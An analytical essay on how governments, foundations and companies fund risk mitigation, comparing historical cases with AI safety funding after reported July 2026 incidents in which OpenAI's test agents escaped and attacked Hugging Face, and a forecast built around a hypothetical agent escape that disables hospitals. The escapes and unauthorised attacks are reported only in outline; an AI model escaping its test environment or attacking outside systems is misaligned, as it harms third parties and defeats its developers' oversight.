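When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Americans understood that a similar rocket could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The following month, an official panel recommended a national shelter programme costing more than $20 billion, but President Eisenhower turned it down. Within months, however, Congress approved about $1.3 billion (about $14 billion in 2023 dollars) to speed up missile programmes and strengthen the bomber force. It also created NASA and paid for science teaching.

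Sputnik led to a large, lasting increase in research funding, but not in funding to protect people on the ground. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million in fiscal 1958 to about $134 million in 1959 and almost $500 million by 1968 ($0.4 billion, $1.4 billion and $4.4 billion in 2023 dollars). Sputnik had persuaded politicians that the country was losing a race with the Soviet Union, and most of the new money was meant to help it win.

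Some of the money spent on missiles reduced the risk of nuclear war if more or better weapons make an attack less likely, but it may have increased that risk if they mostly encourage the other side to build more. We can't tell which from the historical record, because nobody knows how many wars the weapons prevented. It therefore makes sense to count weapons separately from programmes whose only purpose is to reduce nuclear danger.

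The same choice arises for the years since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, maintains American warheads and runs the main civilian programmes to secure nuclear material, detect weapons programmes abroad and respond to nuclear emergencies. The figures for 2026 come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and those for 2027 from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. The constant-dollar columns assume 3% inflation from 2026 to 2027.

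| Fiscal year | Weapons | In 2023 dollars | Nonproliferation | In 2023 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $8.8bn | $11.2bn | $1.9bn | $2.5bn |
| 2022 | $15.9bn | $16.6bn | $2.4bn | $2.5bn |
| 2026 | $24.2bn | $22.4bn | $2.4bn | $2.2bn |
| 2027 (request) | $27.4bn | $24.7bn | $2.4bn | $2.2bn |

The administration requested the 2022 amounts before the invasion, so they are a reasonable baseline. After inflation, the weapons budget grew by 35% from 2022 to 2026, while the nonproliferation budget fell by about 10%. The Defense Department's threat-reduction programme stayed at roughly $350 million a year from 2022 to 2025, so its value also fell after inflation. Private funding was shrinking too, because the MacArthur Foundation was leaving the field.

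The war explains at most part of the rise in weapons spending. The government was already replacing much of its arsenal, and the weapons budget grew by almost 7% a year after inflation from 2016 to 2022. Growth from 2022 to 2026 was slightly faster, at about 8% a year, but only because the 2026 total includes one-off money from outside the yearly budget. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $3.9 billion of this money. Without that money, growth was about 3% a year.

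These figures show that a frightening war, with repeated nuclear threats, did not bring more money for the programmes meant to reduce the danger. They don't show that weapons took money from nonproliferation, because cooperation with Russia on securing nuclear material had largely ended years before, leaving the nonproliferation programme with fewer things to buy. The Department of Energy plans to raise both budgets by 2% a year from 2028 to 2031, which would keep weapons spending at more than 11 times nonproliferation spending, compared with less than five times in 2016.

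### Nunn–Lugar

The best-known threat-reduction programme began without a disaster. In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, and by the end of the year the country had broken up. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed helping the new governments to secure and dismantle the weapons. A Harvard team had just finished a study of the problem, so the senators had a detailed plan ready when their colleagues became interested. The Senate approved the proposal by 86 votes to 8 in November, weeks after Congress had dropped a broader aid proposal.

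The law allowed the Defense Department to redirect up to $400 million of its existing budget, or about $870 million in 2023 dollars, but provided no new money. The department used little of it in the first two years because American officials still had to negotiate agreements and find contractors.

The programme helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons on their territory, and paid to deactivate more than 7,000 warheads. It later expanded to other countries and to biological and chemical weapons. Its yearly budget stayed between about $300 million and $520 million for most of the programme's first three decades. By 2023 the budget had lost about 60% of its original value to inflation.

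A political opening can therefore bring in mitigation funding as effectively as a disaster, if somebody has a plan ready. Fear still played a part, since the coup had made the danger easy to imagine, but action was possible because other governments were willing to accept help. When Russia stopped cooperating two decades later, the programme lost its largest task even though the danger remained.

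### What separates the outcomes

These cases can suggest causes but not establish them, because they are few and are well known partly for what happened in them. An event that briefly frightened officials but changed no budget is unlikely to appear in a list like this. The entries below are also judgements made with the outcomes already known.

| Case | Funding | Deaths at home | Identifiable enemy | Standing agency | Duty in law | Industry that gained |
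|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil defence, 1961–62 | Fell back | None | Yes | Yes | Weak | Little |
| Homeland security, 2001 | Lasted | Almost 3,000 | Yes | New and very large | Strong | Yes |
| Asteroid search | Rose late, lasted | None | No | Very small | Strong from 2005 | Yes, from about 2017 |
| Research and missiles after Sputnik | Lasted | None | Yes | New and old | Some | Yes |
| Nunn–Lugar | Lasted, then lost value | None | A former one | Yes | Weak | Some |
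| Nuclear weapons since 2022 | Continued an earlier rise | None | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes |
| Nonproliferation since 2022 | Flat, losing value | None | Yes | Yes | Some | Little |

Deaths at home are clearly not necessary for funding to last. Among these cases, only the attacks of 2001 caused any, yet funding lasted in several of the others. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, note that Canada and Australia also raised security spending sharply after 2001, though neither had suffered such an attack on its own territory. Deaths are not sufficient either, since COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans but brought little lasting money for preparedness.

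Whether a threat comes from an enemy helps to explain what governments buy better than how long they fund it. After Sputnik and 2001, most of the money went to competing with an opponent or stopping one. Civil defence was aimed at the same enemy as the missile programme, but it could only limit the harm if deterrence failed. It also reminded voters that a nuclear war might happen, which gave politicians another reason to avoid civil defence.

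A standing agency keeps a programme going but doesn't guarantee it much money. Civil defence had an office inside the government department with the largest budget and still lost almost all of its funding increase. The new security agencies of 2001 were much larger. It is much harder to cut a programme with tens of thousands of employees whom travellers see at every airport than one that stocks basement shelters with food and water.

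Asteroids offer a fairly good test of how a legal duty affects funding, because the danger was the same before and after the 2005 law set a new target. The target did not increase funding immediately, but in 2020 auditors used it to point out that NASA was about to break the law, and recommended that NASA ask for the money. NASA agreed, and committed the funding for NEO Surveyor two years later. A legal duty seems to work slowly, by giving a programme's supporters something to cite each year, and it works better when it includes a number and a date that anyone can check.

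Whether an industry gains from the spending comes closest to matching the funding outcomes. The strongest comparison is between nuclear weapons and nonproliferation since 2022, because the same agency runs both and the same war made both seem more urgent. Weapons work supports large laboratories and factories in several states, whose representatives defend it, while much of the benefit of nonproliferation goes to people abroad. American biodefence shows a similar split, as funding for medical products rose while grants to health departments lost value.

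However, the large budgets could have created the contractors and jobs that appear to explain them. The asteroid search also grew tenfold because NASA needed a destination for its human spaceflight programme, before any company or laboratory had much to gain from the search. Most of the lasting increases had support from people who wanted the money for some reason besides the danger, such as jobs, prestige or a place to send astronauts. Kennedy's shelter programme had few such supporters, so little sustained it once people stopped worrying about Berlin.

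## Money for AI safety since the incidents of July 2026

In the four months after OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, funders announced well over $1 billion that could be taken as a response. Little of it was new cash for AI safety. The largest item was access to OpenAI's own products, and another large one was a grant that was already public before the attack. The budget of the American government's centre for testing AI systems stayed at $10 million a year.

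### What became visible

Some time between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face published a post about an attack by an "autonomous AI agent" on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

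The attack fits the definition of a salient event well. OpenAI reportedly did not know about it until Hugging Face's post, so the developer, the public and policymakers all learned of it within days of each other. The best date to start counting new money is 21 July, when OpenAI's confirmation tied the attack to a leading developer's loss of control over its agents. A congressman cited the attack in a budget hearing the next day.

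In September an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI development. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that President Trump made a series of policy changes after that resignation. A commitment from September or later could be a response to the attack, to the engineer's warnings or to both. Treating the events of July to September as one cluster is safer than crediting the attack alone.

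### Funding before the attack

The Biden administration created the American testing centre as the AI Safety Institute, part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Inflation was therefore already reducing the real value of its budget.

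Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times as much, according to the Associated Press. That implies roughly $80 million a year as of November 2026, but a single figure doesn't show whether the British budget rose after July.

Private grants are harder to express as a yearly figure. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. About half goes to global health charities, in what the funder describes as a one-off surge. The other half covers many causes, so Coefficient's AI safety grants for the year must total less than about $1 billion.

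Before the attack, Coefficient made two AI safety grants totalling about $197 million in roughly eight months, so total funding in that period was at least that much. It awarded $36.6 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, and its $160 million grant to Resolution was public by 6 July 2026. If each grant pays out over three years, they provide about $66 million a year, several times CAISSI's budget.

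The $160 million Resolution grant became public at least five days before the agents broke out. An analyst who compared the second half of 2026 with the first could easily but mistakenly count all of it as part of the surge.

The Redwood grant shows how much a response can depend on earlier funding. After the attack, OpenAI brought in outside investigators from Redwood and from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. An organization funded only in late July could hardly have found, hired and trained such people in time. Nunn–Lugar had likewise depended on earlier work.

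### Commitments since July

Of the four largest announcements, only one appears to be new cash.

| Commitment | Public by | New since the attack? | Did the funder cite the incidents? | Cash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution, $160m | 6 July | No | No, it came first | Yes |
| OpenAI's cyber-defence programme, $1bn | 3 September | Partly, as it extends an existing programme | Not directly | No |
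| Canada and Germany to LawZero, C$300m | 16 September | Probably in part | Not by name | Apparently |
| Nvidia's computing for British research, $50m a year | October | Unclear | Unclear | No |

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025. It is building Scientist AI, a system that is meant to monitor and restrain AI agents. BetaKit reports that the C$300 million will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing facilities in Canada. At C$1.40 to the US dollar, the sum is about $215 million, which would cover CAISSI's current budget for more than twenty years.

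The incidents may explain only part of this grant. Bengio's statement mentioned "recent events", which could mean the attack, the researchers' warnings or both. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke instead about homegrown innovation and sovereign AI capacity. The announcement came only eight weeks after OpenAI's confirmation, and two governments would probably need longer than that to agree on a joint grant, especially one with computing suppliers already chosen. The attack may have made the grant larger or brought it forward, and the governments' budget papers from before July would help to show which.

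The governments' justification for the grant may help it last, because a government that wants a national computing industry still has a reason to pay for LawZero's machines after people stop thinking about rogue agents. The same motive could also lead them to move the money away from safety, since the machines can run other AI research.

OpenAI's $1 billion commitment consists of subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, with training and technical support, according to Reuters' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. The first recipients are American water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. OpenAI justified the programme by predicting that AI-enabled attacks would soon become far more common. Reuters, not OpenAI, linked the programme to the July breach.

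The cost to OpenAI may be much less than $1 billion. For example, if a water utility receives a subscription with a list price of $100,000 that costs OpenAI $30,000 to provide, the company can announce the full price but give up only $30,000, or less if the utility later becomes a paying customer. The benefit to the utility could be more or less than either figure, and none of these amounts can be added to a cash grant.

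The programme, the largest sum announced after the escape, also funds computer security rather than work to make AI agents less likely to attack. Better defences protect a utility from rogue agents as well as criminals, but researchers studying how to control agents get nothing from the programme.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has offered computing power rather than money. Computing is a large expense for AI safety researchers, so the offer could free some of their cash for salaries. The computing power counts as mitigation only to the extent that they use it for safety work.

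Lists of funding commitments can also include requests by mistake. On 25 July Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences. He explicitly mentioned the attack, and the sum is large enough to attract press coverage, but the request counts as funding only once someone agrees to it.

The four items in the table total about $1.4 billion, counting one year of Nvidia's offer. Without the grant that came before the attack, the total is almost $1.3 billion. Without the products and computing as well, only LawZero's $215 million is left, which is 15% of the $1.4 billion. If the governments pay it over five years, that is $43 million a year, and if they had already planned half of it, the attack added about $21 million a year. The five years and the half are assumptions, but even the full $215 million in cash is a small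 part of what funders announced.

### The American centre's budget

CAISSI is a useful test because politicians in both parties already wanted to give it more money before the attack. The table below lists the main proposals for its yearly budget.

| Amount a year | Who proposed it | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10m | Congressional negotiators | January 2026 | In the fiscal 2026 law |
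| $27m to $28m | The administration | April 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
| $20m | Representative Jay Obernolte's bill | June 2026 | Through committee, not yet law |
| $100m | Obernolte's amendment to the bill | June 2026 | Withdrawn |
| "Closer to $100 million" | Obernolte, at a hearing | 22 July 2026 | A statement only |

MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reported that the fiscal 2026 amount was part of $55 million for AI research at NIST. House members were already asking for more in April, in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

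Obernolte, a California Republican, had also proposed $100 million before the attack. His bill would put the centre into law and authorise, but not appropriate, $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. At the July hearing he gave about the same figure and said the Hugging Face attack "underscores the urgency" of the centre's work. The attack had given him a new argument for an existing proposal, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

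Two sources give different totals for the administration's request for the centre, apparently because they treat the baseline differently. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, describes a rise from $11 million to $28 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives a new total of $27 million. The difference, about a tenth of the centre's existing $11 million budget, is close to the size of a $947,000 adjustment to existing budgets, which NIST appears to include in the centre's increase and the committee doesn't.

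If Congress provides $28 million for fiscal 2027, the surge is $18 million compared with the $10 million of 2026, but zero compared with the request from April. The true figure is probably in between, since Congress often ignores presidents' requests but several of its members wanted this increase. If Congress instead provides $100 million, the surge is at least $72 million by either measure, and the attack becomes a much more likely explanation.

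The two chambers' bills could provide a better comparison. The House Appropriations Committee reported *H.R. 8845* (2026) on 15 May, two months before the attack, and the Senate committee released its version in mid-November, four months after it. Both committees worked from the same April request, so a much larger amount for the centre in the Senate version would suggest that the attack had some effect. The committees also disagree for other reasons, so the centre's share of NIST's budget would be a fairer measure than the dollar amount.

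The published summaries of the House and Senate bills don't show how much the centre would get. According to Gates and Szakal, the House bill cuts NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $844 million to $725 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives NIST $1.1 billion. NIST received $1.18 billion in 2026, excluding projects that individual members of Congress had requested. Neither bill's figure suggests a large increase for the agency, but the centre is so small that its budget could triple without noticeably changing either one.

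The opening summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* mentions AI, along with quantum science and weather research, among fields that make America more competitive. The administration had similarly justified its own request as a way to achieve American dominance in AI, although most of the new money was for testing AI systems for weaknesses and threats to national security. The same request would have cut NIST's work on biotechnology by $19 million, slightly more than it added for AI. Total NIST funding for catastrophic-risk work could therefore fall even as its AI funding grew.

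The centre's $10 million budget in November is weak evidence that Congress chose not to respond, because the government was still running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that normally keeps programmes at about the previous year's level. Fiscal 2027 had begun on 1 October without a yearly budget law. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that the resolution was due to expire on 11 December. The Senate committee's chair had not said whether it would meet to debate its bills.

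By mid-November 2026, almost four months after OpenAI's confirmation, every proposal for CAISSI had used the yearly funding process, in which even popular increases are slow. Congress can act faster when it wants to, as it did after the anthrax letters and at the start of COVID-19.

More money might not help the centre much until it has stable leadership. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has since stopped publishing its research, although the April request included $5 million to study AI models and publish the results. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the July hearing that the centre needed more resources partly because AI experts can earn far more in industry. The request would pay for 34 new posts, but good candidates may hesitate to join an office whose directors leave so quickly.

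Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now also report informally to the White House. Some people expect this arrangement to bring the centre more money, while critics fear that it will weaken or hide findings that the AI industry dislikes. Both could happen, and the larger budget would then count as a surge in mitigation funding even if the centre's tests had become less useful.

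Most of the American government's visible response has been organisational. Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, asked his science advisers for a report on the risks, and persuaded leading companies to sign a voluntary safety pact. The response would look considerable if we counted new bodies, as Peters and Hogwood did, but it has so far involved almost no money, at least in published budgets.

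Another Senate bill shows that attention to a risk can rise without new money. Senate appropriators were concerned that AI models could exploit unknown software flaws at banks, and they told the Treasury to brief Congress on the risk within 180 days. But they kept the department's main cybersecurity account at its 2026 level of $59 million, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

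### Spending inside the companies

AI companies may have changed their spending more than governments or foundations did, but outsiders can see little of it. In August, OpenAI said it was slowing its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The overhaul counts as mitigation funding because the company has to pay engineers to build and run better controls. The slowdown may also delay products and reduce sales. That loss could be much larger than the spending on the overhaul, but it isn't mitigation funding.

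Reassigned staff are also hard to count. Suppose a company moves 100 engineers, each costing $1 million a year, from new products to securing its test environments. Safety work gains $100 million a year, ten times CAISSI's budget, without a grant announcement or a new hire. The gain is only $50 million if the company moves them back after six months, and there is no gain if they were already doing security work under another title. A useful disclosure would give the number of full-time staff on safety before the attack, soon after it, and a year later, using the same definition each time.

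The totals of large gifts from the AI industry are a poor measure of spending on AI safety, because the gifts cover subjects such as disease prevention. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity linked to OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place fellows in nonprofits.

Companies may also pay for more outside evaluations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both promoted independent firms that evaluate their safety practices. This work could give the field a steady income, but the companies can limit what evaluators see or stop using them. Private evaluations could also weaken the case for a government centre. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies arrange their own evaluations.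 A legislator looking for savings might ask the same question and cut public funding, in which case some of the companies' spending would replace public money instead of adding to it.

### What the first months can measure

Each source of money has its own timetable, so the early figures are best read separately.

| Source of money | First rise, by mid-November | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
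| American government | None in CAISSI's budget | The final fiscal 2027 law and the request for 2028 |
| Canada and Germany | C$300m for LawZero, some of it perhaps planned earlier | Yearly payments, and budget papers from before July |
| Foundations | None clearly separate from earlier plans | Grants sorted by the date of the decision |
| Companies | Up to $1bn in products and support, and unpriced internal changes | Actual use of the products, and safety staffing over time |

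The fiscal 2028 request will be especially informative because it is the first budget that officials could revise in response to the attack before sending it to Congress. When Gates and Szakal presented their timetable in June, NIST's parent department and the White House still had to agree on the request. But fiscal 2028 doesn't begin until October 2027, almost fifteen months after the agents escaped, so public attention may fade before forecasters can tell how the American government responded.

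A small first rise could still be followed by a large one, since budgets for asteroid searches and homeland security kept growing for years after the events that drew attention to them. AI safety budgets could also grow as the technology spreads, for reasons unrelated to the attack.

It is too early to tell how fast the new funding will decline. Estimating its half-life requires three data points, starting with the peak. If American appropriations peak in fiscal 2027, the third will be the fiscal 2029 budget, which Congress is unlikely to settle before late 2028. Another serious incident before then would bring a second increase that would be hard to separate from the first.

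## Estimating the funding available after a larger AI warning shot

A larger AI warning shot might lead to roughly $1.9 billion in funding over five years for work on keeping AI agents under control. This is the middle of three cases, which range from less than $100 million to almost $19 billion. Because the range is so wide, the forecast's steps are more useful than its totals. They show which assumptions matter, and anyone can replace those assumptions as evidence arrives.

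### The event

"A larger warning shot" could mean anything from a morning of lost trading to a thousand deaths, so the forecast needs a specific event. Suppose that in 2027, AI agents escape during one developer's tests and disable hospital computers in two countries for four days. About 20 people die because their treatment comes too late. The cause is established from the developer's logs within a month, and two rivals then admit to smaller escapes of their own.

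| Feature | In this event | If it were different |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | About 20 deaths | With financial losses only, the surge would probably be smaller |
| Cause | Clear within a month | With a disputed cause, money would come later, and more of it would go to general computer security |
| Companies | One at first, then three | With only one at fault, governments might punish that company and fund nothing |

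An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), lists eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to produce an effective response. It has to be likely, come early enough, make an impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People also have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody must have a policy ready. The essay is about stopping the development of AI more intelligent than humans. The conditions for increasing funding are less demanding, since a legislature can pay for safety research while remaining enthusiastic about AI.

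Cyberattacks that disrupt daily life seem to make more of an impression than those that take technical skill. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House stepped in. An attack on hospitals would be closer to the Colonial Pipeline case.

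A deadlier event could bring less money for AI safety if nobody could show that AI caused it. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. A virus designed with an AI model's help might carry no trace of that help, and the company that ran the model might have deleted the conversations or might prefer to hide them.

### Comparison cases

The incidents of July 2026 are the best guide to the lower end of the estimate, because they involved the same danger, agencies and companies as a larger warning shot would. They happened too recently to show how fast funding declines afterward.

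The anthrax letters of 2001 are a reasonable basis for the upper estimate, because they killed few people but revealed a danger for which the government had few programmes. Annual biodefence spending then rose by over $7 billion in 2023 dollars. But the letters arrived weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and the government could spend the money on stockpiling vaccines and drugs that companies knew how to make, whereas AI safety has no equivalent product.

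Funding after the anthrax attacks also suggests a slow decline. Roughly 40% of the increase in state preparedness grants looked permanent until inflation eroded its value, and the rest had a half-life of about four years. Preparedness aid after COVID-19 fell faster, with a half-life of perhaps one to two years.

Homeland security spending after 2001 is a poor comparison, because almost 3,000 people had died and the United States had a foreign enemy to fight. Funding for nuclear security has not surged since 2022, which shows that an event can bring no surge at all. All these cases are famous, so the estimates probably lean too high.

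### Governments

After the events of 2026, Britain pledged more new money than the United States did. On 24 October, three months after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the government announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports that two days earlier, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The money could be a response to either, and some of it may have been coming anyway, since the technology industry's trade body had asked for a larger institute in its budget submission, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

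The institute already had about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. If the £120 million covers three years, it will raise the institute's yearly budget by about 60%. The American centre was still waiting for Congress, although its bill had passed a House committee unanimously. FedScoop reports that the committee's senior Democrat would have supported $100 million a year.

The AI security package totalled at least £415 million. Biosecurity received £165 million and computer security £130 million, leaving 29% for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package as protection against "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", and only the last resembles what happened in July.

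The budget also created a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents. The unit received £40 million, while cyber defences received £154 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit's money is about a tenth of the package, whether or not it is part of the £415 million. Adding everything the institute received raises the share to about a third, but this overstates the share for rogue agents, since the institute also tests models for biological and cyber risks. The range of 10% to 35% is the best available evidence on how much of a government's response goes to the danger that an AI incident revealed, though it comes from only one country.

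### Donors and the price of AI shares

Private money could respond faster, and there may soon be much more of it. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public and the new donors spend 10% of their assets a year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). That would be less than a tenth of all American giving, but four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

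The figure comes from an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have $370 billion to give, and 10% of that per year is $37 billion. Berger's condition is half met. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI has said it may list next year, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

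The 10% is the weakest part of the estimate. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion published in the magazine Asterisk, the political theorist Rob Reich said that wealthy people in earlier booms gave away about 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce only $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Reich worries about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for giving the money to a charity. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted a similar figure but pointed out that some accounts could still pay out nothing.

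Reich also thought the estimate could be far too low. Donors who believe AI will transform the world within ten years have a strong reason to spend now. TNW reports that in Ransohoff's own model, giving approaches $100 billion a year if the companies' valuations double and donors pay out faster.

Little of this money is available yet. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The seven founders have promised 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price. But they can withdraw these voluntary promises, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

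Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropy for climate change, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. If donors gave AI safety 2% of Berger's $40 billion, its private funding would more than double without any warning shot. This growth belongs in the baseline, and only the money donors add because of the event counts toward the surge.

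The same wealth could shrink when the field needs it most. TNW points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies under scrutiny. For example, if the founders gave away 5% of their $112 billion each year and 5% of those gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive $280 million a year.

| | Before the event | After the share price halves |
|---|---|---|
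| Value of the promised shares | $112bn | $56bn |
| Gifts to all causes, at 5% a year | $5.6bn | $2.8bn |
| AI safety, at 5% of gifts | $280m | $140m |
| AI safety, at 10% of gifts | | $280m |
| AI safety, at 15% of gifts | | $420m |

If the founders' stock lost half its value, they would have to double AI safety's share of their giving to keep its funding level, and triple it to raise funding by half. In general, if the stock price falls by a fraction f, AI safety's share must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − f) to make up the loss. The funding shortfall grows if donors also wait for the price to recover before they give.

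The 50% fall is an assumption, but the shares have already moved a great deal without a new accident. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November and had fallen to $82 by the 24th because investors doubted that AI spending would pay off soon enough. By 3 December they had risen to $121.04, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), from a German investor site.

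A warning shot wouldn't necessarily lower the share price. Anthropic raised a record sum four months after the July incidents, which involved its own models. A larger event would hurt shares mainly if investors expected governments to restrict training or sales. The example also exaggerates the danger to the field as a whole, because most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from a Facebook fortune. Donors who have already sold shares also keep the cash if the price later falls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sold over $280 million of shares the day after the listing, about 0.2% of what the founders own.

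### Companies

Companies can respond fastest because they can move staff within days. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised Britain's biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits and access, more than the £165 million in public money. The forecast below values such offers at their cost to the company.

An accident could also leave a company with less to spend. Anthropic has promised its partners nearly $900 billion for computing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If customers left after an accident, the safety team would have to compete with those commitments for less money.

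### Low, middle and high cases

Every number in the next table is an assumption. The baseline already includes the money promised since July. The last column is the share of new money that reaches work on keeping agents under control.

| Source and case | Delay | Surge a year | Permanent part | Half-life of the rest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, low | 18 months | $200m | $20m | 1 year | 10% |
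| Governments, middle | 12 months | $1bn | $300m | 2 years | 30% |
| Governments, high | 6 months | $5bn | $2.5bn | 4 years | 50% |
| Foundations, low | 12 months | $50m | none | 1 year | 50% |
| Foundations, middle | 6 months | $300m | $100m | 2 years | 70% |
| Foundations, high | 3 months | $1.5bn | $750m | 4 years | 80% |
| Companies, low | 3 months | $100m | $10m | 6 months | 20% |
| Companies, middle | 3 months | $500m | $150m | 1 year | 40% |
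| Companies, high | 1 month | $2bn | $1bn | 2 years | 60% |

The low figure for the government surge is about the combined annual value of the British package and the Canadian and German grant to LawZero, assuming the British money is spread over three years and the grant over five. The high figure is about two-thirds of the rise in biodefence spending after the anthrax letters. The middle figure is five times the low one and a fifth of the high one.

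For foundations and other donors, the surge is the amount that people with AI wealth give each year, multiplied by the increase in AI safety's share of that giving caused by the event. In the low case, they give $5 billion a year and the share rises by one percentage point. In the middle case, they give $10 billion and it rises by three points. In the high case, they give Ransohoff's figure of $37 billion and it rises by four points. For companies, the surge is the cost of hiring 100 engineers in the low case, 500 in the middle case and 2,000 in the high case, at $1 million each.

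Adding up the half-life formula over the five years after the event gives

total = share × [s × T + E × h / ln 2 × (1 − 2^(−T/h))]

where s is the permanent part, E is the temporary part, h is its half-life, and T is five years minus the delay. For governments in the middle case, T is four years. The permanent part adds $300 million × 4 = $1.2 billion, and the temporary part adds $700 million × 2 / ln 2 × (1 − 2⁻²), or about $1.5 billion. Of this $2.7 billion, 30% is about $810 million. The formula assumes that funding jumps to its peak when the delay ends, although some budgets have taken years to build up.

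| Five-year total for controlling agents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | $31m | $0.81bn | $9.5bn |
| Foundations | $34m | $0.63bn | $4.8bn |
| Companies | $22m | $0.48bn | $4.4bn |
| **Total** | **$87m** | **$1.9bn** | **$18.7bn** |
| All new money, before applying the share | $0.5bn | $4.8bn | $32bn |

The low and high cases are extreme because they set every input low or high at once. The low total is even smaller than the funding that has probably followed the July incidents. Funding could be that low if people disputed the cause of the warning shot, AI shares collapsed and governments felt they had already acted.

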